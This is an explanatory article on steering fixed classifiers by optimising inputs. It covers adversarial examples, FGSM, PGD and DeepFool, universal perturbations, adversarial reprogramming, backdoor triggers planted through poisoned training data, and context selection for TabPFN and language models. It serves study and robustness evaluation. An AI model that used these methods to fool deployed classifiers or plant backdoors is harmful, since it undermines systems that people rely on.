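# Steering a fixed classifier by optimising its inputs: adversarial examples, triggers and input programs

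## What it means to steer a fixed classifier through its input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "panda" or "ostrich", or a handwritten digit as one of the numerals 0 to 9. Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights from labelled examples, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. Someone who wants a different output can then retrain the classifier or steer it. Steering means changing only the input so that the classifier, with its weights fixed, gives a chosen output.

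The best-known product of steering is the adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines as a natural-looking input made by slightly and carefully changing a genuine one to produce a wrong output. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations on linear classifiers to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they changed the predictions of image networks with barely visible alterations. Researchers have since used the same kind of search to find one pattern that disrupts the classification of thousands of images, to make objects easier to recognise, and to make an image classifier count squares.

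### From input to output

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, often scaled from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the classifier as a function F(x) of the input x alone. The function still depends on the weights, usually written θ, but the notation can omit them because they never change.

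The network first computes one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Because softmax preserves order, that class always has the highest logit, so steering means making one logit larger than the others.

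Training needs a measure of how badly the output fits the correct class y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the probability p that the classifier gives to y. In the example above the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, set the two searches next to each other:

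- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over the weights θ
- steering away from y: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over the change δ, with θ held fixed and δ restricted to a permitted set

Steering toward a chosen class t works the same way, except that one minimises the loss computed with t as the correct label. Researchers call this version targeted, and call the version that accepts any class other than the correct one untargeted.

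Both searches rely on gradients. Training adjusts the classifier using the weight gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The input gradient gives the same rate for each input value. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, can compute either one. Unlike a weight update, which alters the classifier's response to every future input, an input update changes only that input.

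### Measuring the size of a change

With no limit on the change the task would be trivial, because one could swap the photograph of a panda for a photograph of an ostrich. Most work therefore sets a budget, the largest change it allows, and measures the change with a norm. For a change v with values v₁, …, vₙ, three norms matter most here:

- L-infinity, ‖v‖∞ = max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|): the largest change to any single value. A budget of 0.06 lets every value move, each by at most 0.06.
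- L2, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²): ordinary straight-line distance.
- L1, ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |vₙ|: the total amount of change, however it is spread.

The change (0.06, −0.06, 0.06) measures 0.06 in L-infinity, 0.104 in L2 and 0.18 in L1. Some papers instead count the altered pixels or limit the area of a patch. These measures are used mostly for convenience. Carlini and Wagner treat norms as rough approximations of visible difference and acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly. The meaning of a limit also depends on the pixel scale. A limit of 10 for pixels that run from 0 to 255 is the same as a limit of about 0.039 for pixels that run from 0 to 1.

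### A classifier with three weights

A linear classifier small enough to compute by hand shows most of the mechanism. It multiplies each of three input values by a weight, then adds the results and a constant called the bias. The sum is a single score, which is enough for two classes because it represents the difference between their logits. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B.

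Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 0.5), the bias −0.2, and the input x = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4). The score is

2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.2

so the classifier outputs B. Now move every value by 0.06 in the direction of its weight's sign: the first and third up, the second down. The input becomes (0.26, 0.54, 0.46). Each move raises the score by 0.06 times the size of the weight, and the sizes add up to 3.5, so the total gain is 0.06 × 3.5 = 0.21. The score is now 0.01 and the output is A.

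No other change within the same L-infinity limit moves the score further. Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, a lecture at Purdue University, proves this with Hölder's inequality, which implies that a change r can move the score by at most ‖w‖₁ × ‖r‖∞. To move the score by 0.2, some value must therefore change by at least 0.2/3.5 = 0.057. Under L2, the smallest sufficient change is parallel to the weight vector and has length 0.2/‖w‖₂ = 0.2/2.29 = 0.087. Under L1, it alters only the value with the largest weight, by 0.2/2 = 0.1. Each of these minimum changes brings the score exactly to zero, and a slightly larger change in the same direction moves it past zero.

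| Norm to keep small | Cheapest change | L-infinity size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (+0.057, −0.057, +0.057) | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.171 |
| L2 | (+0.076, −0.038, +0.019) | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.133 |
| L1 | (+0.100, 0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The choice of norm determines whether a "small" change is a faint shift across the whole input, a shift proportional to the weights, or one conspicuous edit.

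The same example shows how the two gradients differ. A score of −0.2 corresponds to a probability of 55 per cent for B and 45 per cent for A, and the loss for B is 0.598. The input gradient of that loss is 0.45 times the weights, or (0.90, −0.45, 0.23). The weight gradient is 0.45 times the input, or (0.09, 0.27, 0.18). A person steering the classifier takes the direction of the change above from the signs of the input gradient (plus, minus, plus). The change of 0.06 raises the loss for B to 0.698.

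The direction of a change to the input matters more than its size. If each value moves up or down by 0.06 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the class; the next best gains 0.15, which is too little. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar difference between optimised and random changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hard for people to read, still left 51 per cent of them correctly classified.

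The toy classifier has only three inputs, so it understates the effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that if n weights have average size m, a change of ε per input value moves the score by εmn. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. At the toy classifier's average weight size, a change of 0.06 per pixel would move the score by about 55 instead of 0.21. Real classifiers with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so the effect grows more slowly in practice, but many tiny changes still add up. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the sign rule to a linear classifier that told threes from sevens, changing each pixel by up to 0.25, and raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

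The rule is exact for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the input gradient changes from point to point, so a single step is only an approximation. The stronger gradient methods therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

### What the person steering knows

So far we have assumed white-box access, which in work on steering means being able to read the weights and compute gradients. NIST's broader definition also includes access to the training data, which is not needed to compute the input gradient. With black-box access, one can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as knowing the network's design but not its weights.

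How much black-box access hides depends on what the classifier returns. Suppose the three-weight classifier returns its score. Raising the first input value by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, so the first weight is 2. Repeating this for the other two inputs reveals all the weights after four queries, including one on the original input. If the classifier returns only the class, most small changes to the input leave the output unchanged, and one has to search for the boundary between the classes. NIST calls the first setting score-based and the second decision-based.

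Measuring one value at a time takes many queries for real images. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and a network's gradient would need measuring again after every step. Better search strategies need far fewer queries, and recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. Another method is to train a substitute classifier, use full access to it to find the change, and then try that change on the original. This often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Steering with black-box access is therefore slower and less certain, but still possible.

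### Sorting the methods

The methods in this field share the search over inputs and differ in what they want from it. Four questions separate them.

The change in the three-weight example was calculated for a single input. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues instead searched for one pattern that could be added to any photograph to change a classifier's output. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They limited the change in each pixel value to 10, where the largest value in an average image is about 250. One pattern per network changed the output on 77.8 to 93.7 per cent of 50,000 images not used in the search, depending on the network. Once such a pattern is found, applying it to a new image takes one addition and no further access to the classifier.

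The same optimisation method can steer a classifier towards a wrong output or the right one. The usual search looks for a change to the input that maximises the loss on the correct class. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) minimises that loss instead, producing a sticker or surface texture that makes an object easier to classify correctly. Changing an output also doesn't always make it wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count every changed output as a success, even when the original was already mistaken, so their percentages are not error rates.

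In the cases so far, an output of "ostrich" still means ostrich, correctly or not. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) gave the outputs new meanings in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They placed a small picture of white squares inside a large optimised frame, fed the combined image to an ImageNet classifier, and read its first ten classes as the numbers one to ten, so that "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten. The frame is an input program, and the rule for reading the classes is a label mapping. According to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), input programs and shared disruptive patterns both combine one fixed change with every input, but a program has to produce high accuracy on the new task, while a disruptive pattern only has to produce mistakes.

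That is much harder, and it is impossible with the three-weight classifier. If the first two input values carry the data and the third carries the program, a given program adds the same amount to every score. Changing the program can make A more or less common, but the data always contribute twice the first value minus the second. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming requires a nonlinear classifier, in which one part of the input can alter how the network processes another.

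An input pattern can also work because someone tampered with the classifier's training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker embeds a weakness during training and later activates it with a trigger in the input. The weights are frozen by the time the trigger appears, so in use it may look just like a shared pattern found by optimisation in a classifier nobody tampered with. The two differ in their origin and in what the attacker must control. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Machine teaching, which selects training examples that lead a known learner to a chosen model, also acts before the weights are frozen, so it is not steering in the sense used here.

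| Family | Inputs served by one change | Output sought | Classifier's own task | Training tampered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One | Wrong | Kept | No |
| Shared pattern | Many | Usually wrong | Kept | No |
| Accuracy-raising input | Usually many, such as all objects of one class | Right | Kept | No |
| Input program | All inputs of the new task | Right for the new task | Replaced | No |
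| Planted trigger | Many | Wrong, usually a class the attacker chose | Kept | Yes |

The table omits the size of the change because size does not separate the families cleanly. Most papers define adversarial examples as involving small changes, but a printed patch can be obvious and still count as a shared pattern. Input programs need no size limit, although Elsayed and colleagues showed that they can also be made too faint to notice.

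## Stating the goal, the permitted changes and the cost

Steering a classifier requires deciding which changes to the input to allow, how heavily to penalise them and what output counts as success. These choices define the search problem, so it helps to write them down first. Control theory, the mathematics of guiding a system such as an aircraft toward a desired condition, has a standard form for doing this. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) applies that form to attacks on machine learning.

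It has six parts. The state s is the condition of the system at a given step. The control input u is whatever the controller does at that step, and the permitted set U contains the control inputs available. The dynamics f give the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ). A running cost g puts a price on each action, and a terminal cost G puts a price on the state at the end. The controller looks for permitted actions that minimise

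G(final state) + the sum of g(sₜ, uₜ) over all steps

An infinite terminal cost turns a preference into a requirement, because no reduction in other costs can offset it. The table applies this form to three cases. A test item is an input a classifier receives after training, and poisoning means tampering with training data.

| Part | Changing a test item | Poisoning a training set | Teaching a learner step by step |
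|---|---|---|---|
| State | The image | The model that results from training | The learner's current weights |
| Control input | A change to each pixel value | A whole training set | One labelled example |
| Permitted set | Changes that keep every pixel between 0 and 1 | Training sets of any size and content | Examples within a size limit |
| Dynamics | Add the change to the image | Run the learning algorithm | Take one step of gradient descent |
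| Running cost | Distance from the original image | Distance from the clean training set | 1 per example |
| Terminal cost | Infinite if the class stays the same, otherwise 0 | Distance from the model the attacker wants | Infinite unless the weights reach the target |

The three-weight classifier fits the first column. Moving each input value by 0.05 in the helpful direction raises the score by 0.175, less than the 0.2 needed to reach class A, so the output stays at B and the terminal cost is infinite. Moving each value by 0.06 reaches class A, and the total cost is 0.06. The smallest sufficient change can also depend on which changes are permitted. If the first value were already at its maximum, the other two would have to supply the whole 0.2, and the smallest sufficient change would grow from 0.057 to 0.133.

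The goal in Zhu's version is to find the smallest change that works. The version by Mądry and colleagues fixes the budget instead, so the search always returns a change, even when no change within the budget works, as with the 0.05 above.

### Choosing examples for a learner

The third column is a case of machine teaching, in which the teacher already has the target model. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write a common version as two nested problems:

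- the teacher chooses a training set D to minimise ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² + η × (number of examples in D)
- the learner sets θ̂ to the weights that minimise the total loss on D plus λ‖θ‖²

Here θ* is the target, η is the teacher's penalty for each example, and λ is the strength of the learner's penalty on large weights. Mathematicians call this kind of problem bilevel because the teacher must work out which model the learner would derive from a training set before judging that set.

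A teacher who already knows the target may still need data to teach it. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock can't copy that boundary into a student's head and has to show samples instead. An attacker who has access to a model's training set but not its weights likewise has to teach the model through examples.

A teacher can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose the learner has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold are positive and the rest are negative. With n random examples, the typical gap between neighbours is about 1/n, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes around 1,000 examples. A learner that can ask for the label of any number can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10 questions. A teacher who knows that the threshold is 0.3 needs only two examples: 0.2995 with a negative label and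 0.3005 with a positive one. Any learner that classifies both correctly must put its threshold between them, within 0.0005 of the target. The teacher can increase the precision by moving the two examples closer together, without adding any. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples sufficient to teach the target.

Which examples work depends on the learner. Suppose the target is the line y = θx with θ = 1. A learner that uses ordinary least squares recovers it from the single example (1, 1). A learner that also penalises large weights, with penalty strength λ, estimates θ as xy/(x² + λ). With λ = 1, the same example gives only 0.5. The teacher can correct for this by deliberately setting the label too high and using (1, 2). If λ is actually 2, that example gives 0.67, and the teacher should have used (1, 3).

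When a learner takes examples one at a time, their order also matters. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest sequence of examples that moves a gradient-descent learner from the weights (0, 1) to (1, 0). The best earlier method, which picked the example that brought the weights closest to the target at each step, took 219 examples. Planning the whole sequence reduced this to 151, although the path looked roundabout. From two other starting points, planning reduced the number from 241 to 153 and from 310 to 259.

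### How far the analogy with teaching goes

Zhu and colleagues divide attacks into two levels. A level 1 attack changes a test item so that a fixed model misclassifies it. A level 2 attack changes the training set so that the resulting model meets some condition, such as assigning a particular class to a particular item. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) had already treated level 2 attacks as a teaching problem with a hostile teacher.

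Steering belongs to level 1, where the classifier is fixed and appears only in the terminal cost, to determine whether the change has worked. Testing a candidate change takes one run of the classifier, but testing a candidate training set means training a model on it, so Zhu and colleagues consider level 2 the harder problem. They add that even simple teaching problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Level 1 is also difficult, because the loss of a deep network is not convex in the input and a gradient search can settle on a change that is larger than necessary.

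The central quantity in machine teaching, the number of teaching examples, has no counterpart at level 1, because there is only one item and no learner to combine evidence from several. The relevant quantity at level 1 is the size of the change to that item, so results about the teaching dimension cannot be used to work out how much a photograph must change before the classifier assigns it a different class.

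Control theory also offers less at level 1 than one might expect from the shared notation. Its best tools are for long sequences of actions, whereas a change to an image takes a single step. Zhu finds the control view more interesting when edits are made in sequence and their order matters, such as rotating and cropping a picture. Even then, the control formulation adds up the costs of the individual steps, which is a poor fit for two edits that are each hard to notice but conspicuous together.

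Planting a backdoor combines the two levels. Zhu, in *Introduction to Adversarial ML*, a set of lecture slides, states the attacker's goal as a pair of equations, with θ for the clean model, θ† for the tampered one and x† for an input that carries the trigger:

- θ†(x) = θ(x)
- θ†(x†) = θ(x†) + 1

The tampered model gives the same class as the clean one on ordinary inputs, and the next class in the list on inputs with the trigger. Training a model to satisfy both equations is a level 2 problem, which the attacker can solve, for instance, by adding training images that carry the pattern and a false label. Using the trigger afterwards has the form of a level 1 attack, except that the attacker no longer has to search for a change. Someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the pattern has to search for it, which is the purpose of trigger inversion.

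An attacker who cares about only a few known inputs can skip the second stage. In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) changed the predictions for selected items by adding altered training examples, without changing the items themselves.

### Teaching through the prompt

The levels are less distinct for models that take labelled examples as part of their input. One such model is TabPFN, a neural network for tables that its developers trained once on a large collection of synthetic tasks. A user supplies some rows with known classes, called the context, and the rows to classify, and the network returns class probabilities in a single pass. Language models can classify similarly from examples in a prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

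Choosing the context counts as steering because the weights never change, but the context is also a teaching set. In the control form, the state is the context, and each action appends a labelled row. The running cost is again 1 per example, although an ordinary level 1 attack has no counterpart to the number of examples. The terminal cost measures errors on the rows to classify.

Calling this learning has some mathematical basis. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that, in a simplified linear setting, processing the context has exactly the same effect on the output as one step of gradient descent on the weights. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (Magen and Vardi, 2025) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, after training on many related tasks. It can learn a new task from a number of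 examples proportional to k, the dimension of a subspace that the tasks share. A learner with only the examples in the context needs a number proportional to d, the dimension of the whole input, which may be far larger. Neither proof covers a full-sized model.

TabPFN's performance can depend heavily on which rows it is given as context. *Understanding Context Sampling in TabPFN on Small Tabular Datasets* (Abdullah, 2026) tested 20 random contexts of 16 rows each from a diabetes dataset, and AUC ranged from 0.503 to 0.839. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 256 rows, the average AUC rose to 0.872 and barely varied between contexts.

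It is less clear how to choose the rows well. Abdullah built contexts of 128 rows whose average features matched those of the full dataset. On the diabetes data, these contexts gave an AUC of 0.49, compared with 0.86 for random rows. The matching procedure had picked rows that resembled one another, and he concludes that a context needs variety more than typical averages. Two standard methods for spreading the rows out did about as well as random choice but took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

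Random choice still falls well short of the best possible. In *LUCoS*, Ipas, Gomez-Trenado and colleagues (2026) ran an evolutionary search with access to the labels and found contexts that beat random ones by up to about 0.19 AUC at the smallest sizes. Their method, which chooses rows before anyone has labelled them, recovers 13 to 20 per cent of that gain by spreading its choices across a neural network's internal representation of the table instead of the raw columns. As in the threshold example, a teacher who knows the answers has a large advantage over someone who knows only the inputs.

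A fixed model also removes retraining, the most computationally demanding part of the bilevel problem. To test the effect of an extra example, one appends a row and runs the model again. *When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) uses this to choose which rows to label. For each candidate row and each label it might have, the method measures how much adding the row would reduce uncertainty in the predictions the user needs. With 10 per cent of the available rows labelled, the model kept on average 87 per cent of its full-data performance, corrected for chance, on the eight datasets with the most rows. Frey also found that choosing varied rows works best for the first few dozen labels, and that the uncertainty measure does better later, once the model's predictions have become informative.

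For language models, much of the difficulty is in the search. There are more than 75 million ways to choose 5 examples from 100, and *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) notes that the number of subsets grows exponentially. In *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, Purohit and colleagues (2025) keep a shortlist of promising subsets and test only one at each step, which cut model calls to a seventh without loss of performance. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) is closer to machine teaching. It selects examples by how they would guide the model's learning, an idea from research on shrinking training sets.

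The teaching dimension also carries over to prompts, at least logically. In *Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders*, Ansari, Dutta and Das (2026) ask how many demonstrations a prompt needs to determine an ordering of n items when some pairs may have no order between them. A complete ranking takes n − 1 demonstrations, one for each pair of neighbours, or 3 for four items. If no two items are comparable, it takes n(n − 1), or 12 for four items, because the prompt has to rule out every comparison in both directions. Averaged over all 219 possible orderings of four items, a prompt with 11 of the 12 answers still leaves the last one undetermined about 45 per cent of the time, and no model can then reliably infer it from the prompt alone.

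This theory assumes a learner that discards only the hypotheses that contradict its examples, so another correct example can never hurt. Real models don't behave that way. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, cites recent findings that more examples do not consistently help, especially in smaller models. Careful selection can also make results worse. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a rule that picked rows by the model's attention scores raised the loss on one dataset from 0.0151 with the full context to 0.2302.

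### Three definitions of success

The terminal cost for a test item was infinite if the class stayed the same, so any change of output counted as a success. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions in the literature. Here h is the classifier, c is the true class, x is the original input and x′ is the changed one.

- Prediction change: the output differs from the original output, h(x′) ≠ h(x).
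- Error region: the classifier gets the new input wrong, h(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- Corrupted instance: the output differs from the true class of the original, h(x′) ≠ c(x).

They agree when the classifier was right before the change and the change doesn't alter the true class. Otherwise they can disagree. In an invented example, each input has three yes-or-no features, written as 1 or 0. The true class is positive whenever the first feature is 1, but the classifier outputs "positive" only when all three are 1.

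| Change to the input | Output | True class | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 to 101 | positive to negative | stays positive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 111 to 011 | positive to negative | positive to negative | Yes | No | Yes |
| 101 to 111 | negative to positive | stays positive | Yes | No | No |
| 001 to 101 | stays negative | negative to positive | No | Yes | No |

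In the second row, the classifier labels both inputs correctly, but the attack still succeeds under two of the definitions. In the last row, the true class changes and the classifier's output does not, which counts as a success only under the error-region definition.

Diochnos and colleagues proved that the gap can be wide for classifiers of this type. Suppose the classifier requires 20 features, the true label depends on only 2, and the inputs are random. Changing the prediction takes 10 flipped features on average, but reaching a misclassified input takes at most 3. The classifier is therefore more than three times as robust under the first definition as under the second.

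They recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one that guarantees the classifier has made a mistake. It is harder to apply, because somebody has to establish the true class of every changed input, while the other two definitions need only the classifier's output on the original input or that input's label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider the three nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small, as in much of the work on images. The choice matters more when the changes are large or the classifier is often wrong.

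Targeted steering has a simpler condition, h(x′) = t for the chosen class t, but the output is an error only if t is not the true class of x′. Salman and colleagues designed stickers to make objects easier to recognise, and these succeed when h(x′) = c(x), the opposite of the corrupted-instance condition.

### Which changes to permit

Most work on images permits every change whose size is within a budget, a set called a norm ball. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, this work usually measures size with the L2 or L-infinity norm. A norm ball is easy to compute with, so it suits projected gradient descent, a search that returns to the nearest permitted change after every step. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.06, for example, the change (0.09, −0.02, 0.05) becomes (0.06, −0.02, 0.05). A single number describes the set, so researchers can compare results, and for some networks they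 can prove that no change inside the ball alters the output. But norm balls match human vision only loosely. Moving a whole photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 distance, though few people would notice the shift.

A patch, by contrast, may take any pixel values but only within a small area. A square of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2.8 per cent of an image of 299 by 299. A pixel inside the square may go from black to white, a change of 1 that an L-infinity budget of 0.06 would forbid. Patches can be printed, and they suit cases where the change may be visible but must leave the rest of the scene unaltered.

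A word cannot be changed by a small fraction, so the natural budget for text is the number of words that may be replaced. With 20 alternatives for each word of a ten-word sentence, three replacements allow 960,000 combinations. Applying the gradient directly would not produce a word, but the gradient can still narrow the search. Wu and colleagues faced the same problem with categorical training data such as health records. They used the gradient to shortlist the most influential features, then tested actual substitutions from the shortlist. Word substitution keeps the input readable, and a person can check each edit. However, the assumption that a small change preserves the true class is less reliable for text. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review is one edit, and a classifier that then changes its output is correct.

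With a physical object, the person steering controls a surface, and a camera produces the input. The pixels also depend on distance, angle and lighting, so the change is no longer simply added to the input, and one that works in one photograph may fail in the next. The search has to look for a change that works across a range of conditions, which usually means a larger and more visible one. But the person doesn't need access to the image file, and the same object can steer the classifier in every photograph taken of it.

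## Steering one input

Most work on the search assumes a single digital image and white-box access to the classifier. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based searches. Some of these set a limit on the size of the change in advance, while others look for the smallest change that works.

The first approach was to search for the smallest change that would move an input into a chosen class. Szegedy and colleagues did this for images in 2013 using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. They also noticed that an image altered to mislead one network often misled others. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail in this way because they behave too much like linear classifiers, whereas an early guess had blamed their nonlinearity. If so, a single gradient should often be enough to steer a network, and they built a method that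 uses just one.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one change to the whole image:

x′ = x + ε × sign(input gradient of the loss for the correct class)

Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε. To aim for a chosen class, the attacker computes the loss for that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. This rule changed the three-weight classifier's output from B to A.

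It often works on deep networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST digits and made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87 per cent.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) found in *DeepFool* that on some datasets FGSM could not change every output even with a very large ε. The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss that far away.

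### Many smaller steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α × sign(input gradient at xₖ))

where α is the step size and Π stands for the return to the nearest permitted image. In full, the search runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
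2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and return the best point found.

Cinà and colleagues note that many implementations return the final point of the optimisation even when an earlier one was better, and that different implementations of the same method can give significantly different results.

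Suppose, for example, that the loss peaks when one input value has risen by 0.06, and the budget is 0.1. FGSM jumps to 0.1, past the peak. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches the peak in three steps, but with steps of 0.04 it alternates between 0.04 and 0.08 indefinitely.

Steps can also be too small. Ten steps of 0.01 move a value by at most 0.1, so they cannot use up a budget of 0.3. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD did worse than FGSM, the method it is supposed to improve on, on two tables of cybersecurity data, and attributes this to small steps. PGD overtook FGSM once the steps were at least 0.05. The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps, which is the smallest size that lets the search use the whole budget if it never changes direction.

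In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) present Auto-PGD, a version of the search that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the budget. At intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best point so far. In the example above, halving the step from 0.04 to 0.02 takes the search to the peak from either side.

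Adding more steps of a fixed size helps less. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few steps, and Croce and Hein consider the number of steps a misleading measure of a search's strength for this reason. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found the same levelling off in 20-step runs on three kinds of network.

Restarting from other random points guards against a poor start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points would be, but their losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find a significantly higher loss. Later results from Croce and Hein weaken this argument, because Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on robust networks trained by Mądry's group than a version of PGD run at seven different fixed step sizes. Many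 restarts can reach similar losses because they all stop short of a higher loss in the same way.

### The nearest boundary

A minimum-distance method has no preset budget. To see how it works, suppose a linear classifier with two input values and three classes gives an input logits of 2.0 for class A, 1.4 for B and 0.2 for C, so it outputs A. B's weights minus A's are (3, 0), so raising the first value by 0.1 brings B's logit 0.3 closer to A's. C's weights minus A's are (0, 4), so raising the second value by 0.1 brings C's logit 0.4 closer.

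The L2 distance to each boundary is the gap between the logits divided by the length of the weight difference:

| Class | Gap to A | Length of weight difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.6 | 3 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.8 | 4 | 0.45 |

An untargeted search reaches B with a change of 0.20, while a search targeting C needs 0.45. C's logit gap is three times B's, but the change needed is only 2.25 times as large because C's logit responds more strongly to the input. If the weight difference for C had length 10, its boundary would be 0.18 away and C would be easier to reach than B, even though C has the lowest logit.

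The two directions in this example are at right angles, so moving towards C leaves the gap between A and B unchanged. If the directions overlapped enough, B would overtake A on the way, and the search would need more than 0.45 to put C ahead of both.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool method applies this calculation to deep networks. It treats the network as a linear classifier around the current point, computes the distance to each boundary, and moves the point to the nearest one. The real boundaries are curved, so this step may not change the output, and the method repeats the calculation at each new point until the output changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to move the image past the boundary.

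On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's average change was 0.19 per cent of the image's L2 length. FGSM, with its budget set just high enough to mislead the network on 90 per cent of images, needed 4.7 per cent. Measuring in L2 favours DeepFool, because FGSM is designed for L-infinity. DeepFool was also slower, taking 0.8 seconds per image against 0.08 for FGSM. On one MNIST network, the older L-BFGS search took more than 4 seconds per image, against 0.11 for DeepFool, and found slightly larger changes.

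DeepFool takes the shortest step available at each iteration, which does not guarantee the smallest total change. Users also cannot give it a target class, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of these methods.

### Which loss to follow

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, because training already uses it. The main alternative is the logit margin, which is the highest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit. The margin is −0.6 in the three-class example, and it becomes positive exactly when the output changes.

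The gradients of the two losses point in different directions. The margin's gradient depends only on the leading rival, so in the example it points straight at B's boundary, 0.20 away. The cross-entropy gradient adds up the directions towards all the rivals, each weighted by its probability, which here gives 0.32 times the direction to B plus 0.10 times the direction to C. An input moved in this combined direction crosses into B after 0.216, about 8 per cent farther.

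Cross-entropy fails more seriously when the classifier is very confident. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000, to 2,000, 1,400 and 200, leaves the classifier's decision on every input unchanged but lowers B's probability below 10⁻²⁶⁰, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Every weight in the mixture is then zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network for which almost all input gradient values were zero and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant.

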